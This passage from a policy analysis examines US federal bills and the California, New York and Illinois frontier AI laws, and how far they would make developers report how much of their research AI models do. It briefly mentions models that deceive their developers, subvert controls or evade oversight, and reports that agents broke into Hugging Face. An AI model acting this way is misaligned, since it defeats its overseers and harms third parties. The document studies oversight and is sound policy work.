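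The seven-day deadline works better for a theft of model weights than for a gradual trend, because a company usually knows the day it discovered a theft. If models lead 4% of research in March, 9% in April and 15% in May, it is unclear when the seven days begin. Commerce could solve this by setting levels, such as 10% and 25%, and requiring a report within seven days of passing each one.

The developer's own beliefs matter too. The test-case developer hasn't concluded that its models pose a catastrophic risk, but this bill requires only a belief that the ability "could have serious implications". A company whose leaders had publicly warned about self-improving AI would struggle to deny believing this. A company that had never studied the question could deny it more easily, so the clause gives companies some reason not to study it.

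In return for candour from companies, the bill limits how governments could use their reports. No government could use the information in a report to regulate the developer or to penalise it for anything except a breach of the reporting duty. Agencies could use the information to respond to risks to national security or public safety, and could still act on evidence they had obtained independently. If a report showed an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, Commerce would have 48 hours to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs.

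These protections would probably produce fuller reports, but they would also make the reports less useful. For instance, if a report showed that a developer had stopped checking its models' code, Commerce might be unable to base a rule requiring the developer to resume the checks on that report, unless it could present the rule as a response to a security or safety risk. The bill partly offsets this by giving Commerce strong powers to enforce the reporting duty. Commerce could inspect records, issue subpoenas and take sworn testimony to find out whether a developer had left something out.

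On the literal reading, the test-case developer would not have to report the rise. On Moran's apparent reading, it would probably have to report that its models could automate research, and to do so within seven days of realising it. It would not have to give the figures on either reading.

### The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act

The *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), also introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, comes closest to requesting the right information. Its sponsors are George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican. In *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Whitesides said that Washington was "essentially flying blind" on how fast companies were automating research.

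The bill would amend the law governing the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the part of Commerce that houses the government's AI testing centre. The institute signs memorandums of understanding with developers before it tests their models. Under the bill, it could sign such an agreement for testing before release only if the developer promised to disclose, on request, how far AI had been involved in the research and development behind the tested model. The bill gives three examples of what evaluators could request:

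- a metric that the developer already keeps in the ordinary course of business;
- an estimate of how far AI did the work without human review;
- the method behind that estimate.

The evaluators would also have to test whether the model could do AI research autonomously.

The request for existing metrics is a good idea. It would cover the test-case developer's percentage exactly, and it would take the developer almost no work because the figure already exists. It also avoids a problem with OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that several of the blueprint's most important requirements depend on metrics for self-improvement that do not exist yet. A government that starts by collecting whatever companies already measure can learn which metrics are useful before it prescribes any. But a company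 could stop keeping a metric it didn't want to disclose.

The estimate of work done "without human review" is a weaker measure for the test case. In Anthropic's index, a person supervises even the tasks that models lead. If the developer's staff glanced at the results of every task, the developer could truthfully estimate that AI did almost none of the work without review, although models led 26% of it.

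The larger problem is that no developer has to take part. MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, reported that Harrigan's office called participation voluntary and said the bill would create no new mandates for companies. The bill's text supports this, because it restricts what the institute may sign and imposes nothing on a developer that refuses to sign. A developer that disliked the new condition could withdraw from testing, and the government would then lose the safety tests as well.

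The condition also applies only to testing before deployment. The test-case developer has not released the models that do its research, so it may have no reason to submit them. If it later offered a successor for testing, evaluators could ask, perhaps a year after the rise, how much AI had contributed to that model, but they would have no right to the same information about the company's research as a whole.

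### A duty aimed at research automation

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed a more direct duty. Its August blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), would require developers to file confidential disclosures on the automation of their research every quarter and after any material change. The government would publish aggregate figures in an annual report. One purpose is to keep federal safety standards from falling behind research inside companies. According to DiMolfetta, the group's October framework came while a task force under Jay Clayton was working out the government's relationship with developers.

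Of all the federal designs, this one fits the test case best. The quarterly filing would show a steady rise in the figure, and the filing on material change would show a sudden one. The design would work only if the form specified which figure to report and how to define it. Confidential filings would also avoid most commercial objections to publishing such figures. However, the annual public report could obscure a sharp rise at one company by giving only an industry average.

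Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has proposed a ban instead of a reporting duty.

### What preemption would do to state reports

The FRONTIER Act would preempt some state laws, meaning that federal law would override them. It would stop states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reports. States could still protect children, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, set rules for their own purchases, and enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers.

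The bill forbids states to "enforce" such requirements as well as to adopt them, which suggests that it covers existing laws, though a state might argue that the word "new" protects them. Trahan's office also says the clause targets the existing frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Lawyers at DLA Piper had already warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the June draft could displace the same three laws.

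If the bill passed as introduced, developers could stop sending those states the reports that the states' frontier laws require. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal summaries and incident reports, and could sue developers that failed to file them. But states could no longer decide what developers had to tell them about catastrophic risk. California, for example, couldn't add the share of AI-led research to its own catastrophic-risk reports.

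There could also be a gap between the two systems. The bill sets no later start date for preemption, so preemption would presumably take effect on enactment. Commerce would have 180 days to set up the channel for federal reports, and developers would have at least a year to publish their frontier AI frameworks. For up to six months, developers might not have to report on internal use to anyone. The test-case developer's entire rise could happen within that period. Congress could easily prevent this gap by delaying preemption until the federal reports began.

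A state might still be able to collect the figure on other grounds. The bill preempts state disclosure requirements about a model's capabilities, training or deployment only where they relate to catastrophic risk. A state that wanted to know how AI was changing research jobs could require every large AI company to report the share of its research that AI models led, and argue that this was an economic statistic. Developers would certainly challenge such a law in court, and the outcome is hard to predict.

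The best argument for preemption is that a single definition makes figures comparable. If one state counted tasks and another weighted them by hours, the hypothetical laboratory in the previous section would report 26% to one and 10% to the other, and neither state could easily compare its figure with others. But the FRONTIER Act neither defines research automation nor requires a figure for it, so it would prevent states from experimenting in this area while providing no federal measure. Preemption would be much easier to justify in a bill that required the figure.

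### Prospects in the next Congress

None of the three bills has become law. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), showed no action by early September beyond the bill's referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. The AI Incident Reporting Act went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce in June.

Congress usually passes a defence bill at the end of the year, and members often try to attach other legislation to it. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) describe AI provisions that could be added to this year's bill, but these concern chip exports to China, not reports on research.

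Any bill that has not become law by the time the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Its sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but it will get a new number and have to restart the committee process.

After November's elections, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the new Congress. Whitesides and Moran will lead a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, so the sponsors of two of the reporting bills will be working together. Lau and colleagues also report that Democrats plan to investigate whether AI companies have disclosed their safety incidents. Committees can use subpoenas in these investigations, and could request figures on research automation from a specific company long before any bill passed.

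Legislation will be harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so the Democrats will need at least four Republicans. President Trump could also veto a bill, and the Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. A reporting law will therefore probably need Republican support, which makes Obernolte's position important.

Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would displace only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also widen the duty to report incidents and require developers to disclose recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build their successors with "little human involvement") and to have it audited. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

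The revised bill could become the first proposal in Congress that would require the test-case developer to report the rise. Under the narrower preemption, states could also keep their own stricter reporting requirements. The bill's effect would depend heavily on how it defined "little human involvement". If the definition covered only research that no person supervised, the test-case developer could say that people still supervised all of its research, and would have nothing to disclose.

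## California: quarterly reports on internal use

California already requires the kind of reports that the FRONTIER Act would send to the Commerce Department. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to send the state regular, confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The test-case developer could comply without mentioning that its models now lead 26% of its research, because the law requires it to report on its risk assessments but not on how much of its research is automated.

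### Who must report

The Act defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. The total includes fine-tuning and other later training, so a company can't stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. The definition applies whether or not the model is released.

Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only these companies must publish a frontier AI framework and send summaries on internal use. Smaller frontier developers must publish a short report when they release a model, report critical safety incidents, avoid false statements about catastrophic risk and respect whistleblowers' rights.

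The revenue test leaves much the same gap as the FRONTIER Act's, because a laboratory with no sales would not have to send the state summaries. It would still have to report incidents, but California's civil penalty applies only to large developers, so the Attorney General would need another statute to punish it for hiding one.

A second gap is that the summaries cover only "frontier models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer could train a smaller model on the output of its largest one, stay below that threshold, and use the smaller model for most of its research. The smaller model's internal use would then arguably fall outside the reporting duty.

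Closing these gaps would take new legislation. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Under the final Act, the state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but can only recommend that the Legislature change them.

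### What the state receives

A large developer must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" that it has made of the internal use of its frontier models. Cal OES also coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires.

Catastrophic risk has almost the same meaning as in the FRONTIER Act. It is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident involving a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model that evades control. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage.

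The summary is due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and communicates to Cal OES in writing. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would need the Commerce Department's consent to use a different schedule, but California's law requires no consent. A court would presumably find a five-year schedule unreasonable, but an annual one would be much easier to defend. With annual summaries, the whole rise in the test case could happen between one summary and the next.

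The Act creates three other kinds of report, and the test case shows how little each would add.

| Report | Trigger | Deadline | Public? | What the test-case developer would disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Being a large developer | Yearly review; changes within 30 days | Yes, with redactions | How it manages internal use in general |
| Transparency report | Release of a new or substantially modified model | At or before release | Yes, with redactions | Nothing until it releases a model |
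| Internal-use summary | An assessment of catastrophic risk | Three months, or the developer's own schedule | No | That it found no catastrophic risk |
| Incident report | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | No | Nothing |

The duty to report incidents is narrower than it looks. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized also counts. The last category, as in the FRONTIER Act, is deception by a model that subverts its developer's controls and shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it.

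In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A similar attack that injured no one would probably be reportable only if the agents had deceived their own developer in the way the Act describes. The theft of a model's weights would not be reportable if it injured no one.

A large developer that fails to send a required document or report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect it. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act's maximum is $1 million for each day.

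### How a developer could automate most of its research and report nothing about it

The gap is easiest to see by following one developer through the Act.

1. The developer publishes a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risk from internal use. The Act lists the subjects to cover, but the developer sets its own thresholds. A California State Assembly analysis of September 2025 noted that the bill prescribed no particular standards for these disclosures.
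2. Its models start to design and run more of the experiments. It hasn't released them, so it owes no transparency report.
3. It assesses the models for catastrophic risk. As under the FRONTIER Act, automated research matters only if the developer thinks it makes one of the listed harms more likely.
4. It decides that the risk is not foreseeable and material, because people still supervise the work and its monitoring has found nothing alarming.
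5. It tells Cal OES that it has assessed the internal use of its frontier models and found no catastrophic risk. The Act doesn't require it to add how much the models are used, or for what.
6. The share of research that models lead keeps rising. Nothing goes wrong, so there is no incident to report, and the next summary repeats the last one.

The developer could follow these steps just as lawfully if its models led 90% of the research.

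The Act could still prompt a developer to disclose how much of its work models lead. The framework must explain how the developer reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to use a model "extensively internally", and how it handles the risk that a model will get around oversight. If models lead a quarter of the work, a serious review would have to consider whether people can still check it, and a conscientious developer would probably give the figure in its summary. A developer that falsely told Cal OES its internal use had barely changed could breach the Act's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it can avoid that danger by not describing the extent of its internal use.

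Suppose the test-case developer's share starts rising in February and reaches 26% in August, and the developer sends summaries at the end of March, June and September. From each summary, Cal OES would learn that the developer uses its models internally and has found no catastrophic risk, but not that the share had risen.

### Whether an employee could fill the gap

The Act forbids frontier developers to retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to the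 retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

These protections are strong but apply only to "covered employees", a small group responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The earlier version that the Assembly committee analysed would also have protected contractors.

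An engineer who trains models may think the state should know that models now lead 26% of the research, but probably isn't a "covered employee" under the whistleblower rules. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation of law, but keeping the figure private doesn't violate any law. Even a covered employee would be protected only with reasonable cause to believe that the rise posed a specific and substantial danger. The state's advisers now recommend widening the definition of a covered employee, but this would help expose hidden incidents much more than an unreported trend.

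### The first year

Little about the first year of filings is public. Cal OES runs a confidential portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries. As of August 2026, its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* repeated the Act's sentence on summaries but included no guidance on what a summary should contain and no count of those received. The Act doesn't require a count. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information only about incidents.

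Cal OES is also limited in what it can do with the summaries. The Act requires it to review incident reports but doesn't require it to review summaries. The Act also doesn't expressly empower it to demand the full assessment behind a summary or to question the developer. Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the Legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. The Act doesn't list internal-use summaries among the documents they may share, and Cal OES must restrict those summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The Act doesn't expressly forbid sharing them, but a cautious official would probably assume that it wasn't allowed. So even if a developer volunteered the 26% figure, it might reach only a few people in an emergency agency.

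Critics expected verification to be weak. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concluded that the Act requires developers to disclose their intentions, but that verified compliance is necessary.

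Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, are more favourable and see the Act as a way to generate evidence for later policies. In this approach, companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies then check the claims. California has hardly built the means to do this checking for internal use. *Trust but Verify*, as the study is titled, argues that early choices, such as how detailed frameworks should be and how officials sort through information about incidents, will shape the system for years. It recommends that the state strengthen its capacity for evaluation, get enough information on serious incidents, and respond to the possibility of recursive self-improvement.

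The study describes recursive self-improvement as the point when AI "fully automates AI R&D". A developer at 26% is far from that point. If California waited for full automation before collecting figures, they would come too late to give any warning.

The pool of expertise is also small, as the later jobs of people who worked on the study show. One member of its writing group has since joined Cal OES, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has gone to OpenAI.

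### The recommendations of November 2026

In September 2026, Newsom signed laws that create a framework for independent auditors of AI systems. He then issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which cited AI agents that had defeated companies' security protocols. The order led to *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report the state's Government Operations Agency wrote after consulting Cal OES and four outside experts.

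*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says that the report calls for transparency into automated AI research. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the report recommends requiring developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The report also recommends cutting the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, and letting the state limit the use of AI to design AI.

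Disclosure of computing power would probably catch the test case, if the state defined the required figure well. At the hypothetical laboratory in the second section, the quarterly cost of running models internally rose from $10 million to $50 million, while the share of research they led rose from 1% to 26%. A filing that listed this cost separately would show the fivefold increase. But if the developer could report all its research computing as one total, the filing would show a rise from $560 million to $600 million, or 7%, which would give an official no reason to ask about it.

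The proposed limit makes the definition even more important. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin describes the limit as a cap on the computing power that a company can devote to having AI do AI research. The state would need regular figures to enforce the cap, but the reporting duty doesn't depend on the cap and might work better without it, since a cap would give companies a stronger motive to classify their research computing as something else.

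The recommendations have no legal force. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

### What would bring automation figures in

Cal OES could start without a new law, by adding a line to its portal for the share of research that AI models lead, or by publishing a sample summary that includes this figure. Companies that already publish such figures would probably provide them. However, the Act lets Cal OES make regulations only to recognise federal incident-reporting rules as a substitute for California's. A California agency generally can't enforce a general rule that it hasn't adopted through formal rulemaking. Developers could therefore leave the line blank, and the state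 would most want figures from those that did.

A short amendment would be more reliable. It could require every large developer to report three items within two weeks of the end of each quarter, whether or not it had assessed any catastrophic risk:

- the computing power it used to run models on AI research and development;
- any measure it already keeps of how much of that work its models lead;
- the method behind each figure, and any change in the method since the last report.

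The amendment would also have to change some related clauses. The current ban on false statements covers statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework, so it might not cover a false automation figure. The list of reports that Cal OES may share would need to include the new filings, and Cal OES would need power to revise the definitions by regulation. The developer should not be able to choose its own reporting schedule.

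Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* raises the main practical objection to regulation in this area. It accepts that the public now relies on faith in the laboratories, but doubts that policymakers could design good standards for safety, security or testing. That doubt is a reasonable objection to a rule about how to build a model safely, but a much weaker objection to a requirement that companies report figures they have already calculated. A badly chosen figure does little harm, and the state can replace it the next year.

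Wiblin, who supports the state's plan, thinks a court challenge is a bigger risk to it than preemption by Congress. Two constitutional objections would be central to any such case.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, including speech by companies. Developers challenging a reporting requirement would cite *X Corp. v. Bonta* first. A California law required large social media companies to report to the Attorney General twice a year on whether and how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation. The state would publish the reports. X, formerly Twitter, sued, and in September 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that X was likely to win. The court treated the reports as opinions on politically contested subjects and therefore applied strict scrutiny, which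 requires a law to serve a compelling interest by the narrowest means. California later settled and agreed not to enforce that part of the law.

Courts more readily uphold requirements to disclose facts. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a state can require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome. The case concerned a lawyer's advertisements, and it is unsettled how far the rule extends to reports unrelated to advertising.

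California's existing summaries may be more vulnerable to legal challenge than the figures the Act leaves out, because whether a developer's models pose a catastrophic risk is a prediction on which experts disagree intensely, while the computing power it used last quarter is a fact. The state could reply that a developer only has to summarise an assessment it has already made, and can reach whatever conclusion it likes.

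California might also reply that the summaries are confidential, but confidentiality alone would not be enough to avoid strict scrutiny. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, decided three weeks before the X case, the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that online companies write reports on how their services might harm children. The companies would have given those reports to the Attorney General on request, not to the public. The court still applied strict scrutiny because companies had to form and express opinions about harm.

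A similar distinction appeared in litigation over California's climate laws. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit temporarily blocked a law requiring companies to report their climate-related financial risks, but declined to block another requiring them to report their emissions. The order was brief and preliminary, so it is only a hint that judges are more comfortable with requirements to report figures than with requirements to assess risk.

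The closest case about AI is xAI's challenge to Assembly Bill 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a general description of their training data. xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compelled speech, was too vague and took its trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal district judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. That helps California, since confidential quarterly reports require less of developers than publication does. But the ruling was preliminary and came from a trial court, so it does not bind other judges.

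### Trade secrets

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property. Monsanto had given federal regulators health and safety data to register its pesticides, and objected when the government proposed to disclose some of the data and use it to assess competitors' products.

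The outcome depended on the law in force when Monsanto filed its data. Between 1972 and 1978, the statute guaranteed confidentiality for data that companies marked as trade secrets, so Monsanto could reasonably expect the government to keep those data secret, and breaking the guarantee could be a taking. After 1978, the statute specified which data the government could use and disclose. A company that still filed, in return for permission to sell its pesticide, could not reasonably expect the government to keep those data secret.

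Requiring a confidential report on research automation carries fairly low legal risk, because a trade secret loses its value when competitors learn it, and a developer whose figures stay inside Cal OES still has its secret. Requiring publication would be riskier, because a Californian developer would receive nothing in exchange for its figures, whereas Monsanto received a licence to sell in exchange for its data. A federal appeals court relied partly on that kind of difference in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), when it struck down a Massachusetts law that let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand.

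If California collected figures under a guarantee of confidentiality and later published them company by company, developers could cite *Monsanto* and demand compensation. The Legislature should therefore state at the outset who may see the figures, when the state may release aggregates, and whether older figures become public after a set number of years.

### How far confidentiality helps

A confidential filing of facts avoids the worst feature of the law in the X case, because the developer doesn't have to announce a view on a contested subject. It also avoids most of the commercial harm. But some automation figures require more judgement than others. Deciding whether a model "led" a task means judging how much direction the person gave, and a developer could argue that the state was forcing it to endorse a disputed theory of what counts as automation. Figures for computing power and agents'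 running time are less open to that objection. For the share of research that models lead, the state could ask for whatever measure the developer already keeps, under the developer's own definition, though this would make it harder to compare developers.

The state would also need to show that it used the information. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities file confidential lists of their major donors. Officials had rarely used the lists in investigations and had accidentally put many of them online. The ruling rested on freedom of association, which disclosing a computing budget hardly threatens, but a developer would still make the comparison. The state would be in a stronger position if the office collecting the quarterly figures analysed them and could point to questions it had asked and decisions it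 had changed as a result.

The summaries on catastrophic risk are easier to challenge in court than the figures, so legislators should put the figures in a separate subsection. The Act already provides that if a court strikes down one provision, the others survive. The state could then still receive the figures even if it lost the summaries, which contain the developers' opinions about their models.

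## New York and Illinois: registration, agency rules and audits

California's legislature would have to amend its law before the state could demand figures on AI research automation. New York may not need an amendment, because its law lets a state office write rules. Illinois will make developers pay for independent audits. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027 and borrow most of their definitions from California's, including those of a large frontier developer and catastrophic risk. Neither requires developers to report how much of their research their models do.

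### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she thought the original imposed broad obligations without being specific enough. She signed the final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), on 27 March 2026.

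The supervisor is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported that DIGIT made its first full-time hire, a deputy director for the Act, in September 2026. The state has budgeted $10.4 million to implement the Act, according to the Ukrainian outlet Finance.ua, and large developers must share the office's running costs. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reported that a new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review developers' frameworks.

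Large developers must send DIGIT the same kind of quarterly internal-use summaries as in California, but they need the office's agreement to use a different schedule. The office may pass the summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sharing them through a platform that financial regulators already use.

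Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or having enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is the same as California's, so the test-case developer would have nothing to report.

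The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These penalties apply to missing or non-compliant documents, unreported incidents, misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

The Act is also limited geographically to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York ...". A developer that kept a model inside its Californian offices and data centres could argue that the Act doesn't cover that model, even if it sold other models to New Yorkers. That argument would be much weaker if the developer had researchers in New York who used the model. The rest of this section assumes that the test-case developer has research staff in both New York and Illinois.

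### What registration adds

From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the developer's names and addresses, its main owners and three contacts for official inquiries. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if a model gets a new owner or the information changes materially.

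If a law only requires companies to report, an agency that receives nothing from a company can't easily tell whether the company is exempt, has nothing to report or is ignoring the law. Registration gives the agency a list of the companies that owe it reports and someone to contact when a report doesn't arrive. New York must also publish the list, so journalists and competitors can notice if a company is missing.

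Registration is still much weaker than a licence, because the Act doesn't let the office refuse a complete statement or cancel one because a developer's research looks dangerous. After a hearing, the office can fine an unregistered developer $1,000 a day. A full year of fines would total $365,000, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for even the smallest company covered. The Attorney General's larger penalties probably apply too, because the statement is a document that the Act requires. A state spokesperson declined to tell The Paypers how the state would enforce registration.

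In the test case, the standard items in the statement would not cover the automation of research. The developer could register in December, keep the same address, owners and contacts, and have no reason to update its statement as its models took over a quarter of the research.

### Whether New York could require automation figures by rule

Section 1429 of the Act authorises the office to adopt rules that implement the law. The office also "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements for information to facilitate safety and transparency", if it determines that this would serve the Act's purpose. The section lists examples, including information after an incident and the transmission of frameworks to the office, but does not limit the requirements to these.

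There is a good argument that this power covers automation figures. If it extended only to reports the Act already requires, it would add almost nothing to the general power to implement the law. The legislature's findings also call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures" and for more public information about frontier capabilities. A quarterly figure for the share of research led by models would fit that description better than a developer's own summary of its risk assessment. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the department's rulemaking authority broad.

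A developer would point to the words "may consider". The previous sentence authorises the office to "adopt" rules, so the legislature knew how to grant that power and arguably chose a weaker one here. On this reading, the office can study new reports and recommend them in its annual report, but only the legislature can require them. The developer could also argue that courts often interpret general words in light of the examples beside them. The examples here concern incidents and safety documents, whereas the share of AI-led research would be a new measurement of how a company works.

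The broad reading seems stronger, because an office doesn't need a statute's permission to consider a rule, and the sentence appears under the heading "Rulemaking authority". The examples are a more serious problem for this reading, but the office could reduce it by tying the figure to catastrophic risk, since people can check less of the models' work as the models' share grows.

New York's courts also limit how much policy an agency can make. In *Boreali v. Axinn* (1987), the state's highest court struck down smoking restrictions that a public health council had adopted after legislators repeatedly failed to pass their own. In 2014, it used similar reasoning to strike down New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks. The court considers, among other things, whether the agency was filling in the details of a policy or making its own without legislative guidance. A rule requiring automation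 figures would probably be upheld, because the Act already requires reports on internal use and the rule wouldn't restrict anyone's research. A rule that capped the share of research that models could lead would be much harder to defend.

The office has two other routes that don't depend on the words "may consider".

The agency could use its general power to specify what a summary of an internal-use assessment must contain, including how extensively the developer uses its models and any measure it keeps of the research they lead. This would be the most cautious rule, since it only adds detail to an existing duty. But the duty applies to "any assessment" the developer makes, so a developer that made none could claim it had nothing to summarise.

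The office could also use the registration form to require reporting on research automation. The disclosure statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and a material change triggers a renewal. If the office required the share of research led by models, the test-case developer would enter 1% and have to update the figure well before it reached 26%. However, the Act lists only names, addresses, owners and contacts for the statement, so a court might conclude that the legislature meant the form to identify companies, not to monitor their research.

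Requiring a separate quarterly report under section 1429 would therefore be the most useful option, while requiring the expanded summary would be the safest. The office could adopt both requirements in one rule and provide that each remains in force if a court strikes down the other.

A New York agency normally has to publish a proposed rule and accept comments for 60 days, so a rule proposed in January could bind developers by the summer. The office could later change a definition the same way, without waiting for legislators, which is the main advantage of agency rules for a subject that is still measured crudely. But a new governor's officials could repeal the rule by the same procedure.

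The office would also need to protect the figures. The Act exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from the state's public records law, but it doesn't mention other reports the office might create. Developers would have to rely on the general exemption for trade secrets, which requires them to show competitive harm. Putting the figures in the internal-use summary would avoid most of this problem.

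### What New York had done by December 2026

New York's preparations mostly concern registration and filing. The department opened its portal in November. Under its guidance, internal-use summaries are due within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. As of early December, the office did not appear to have proposed a rule on additional reports.

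On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Hochul has said she is looking for ways to build on the law. One possibility she raised is requiring safeguards such as a "kill switch", as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*.

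Under current law, the test-case developer could omit the share of AI-led research from its summaries, as it could in California. If a rule required the developer to report the share as it stood at the end of each quarter, and the share rose from February to August 2027, the filing due by 30 July would already show much of the increase.

### Illinois: an audit from 2028

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315) in July 2026. The act also requires quarterly internal-use summaries, which go to the state's emergency management agency. It adds an annual independent audit, which has no counterpart in California's or New York's frontier laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

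Every large frontier developer must hire an auditor each year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor must have access to technical experts in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the results. A developer that skips the audit faces the same maximum penalties as in New York.

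The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the Act. METR calls this a procedural audit because it tests whether the developer followed the required processes, not whether its models are safe. METR mainly discusses the published framework and the transparency reports, but section 10 also requires developers to send internal-use summaries and bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor should check compliance with those rules too.

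The auditor would probably see the figures on research automation. As in California, the developer's framework must cover its safeguards for internal use. To check whether the developer followed the framework, the auditor would have to read the records of its decisions about that use. The Act entitles the auditor to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies.

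Consider three summaries that the test-case developer might send.

- It says that it has assessed its models and found no catastrophic risk, but it never made the assessment. The auditor would ask for the assessment and discover that it didn't exist.
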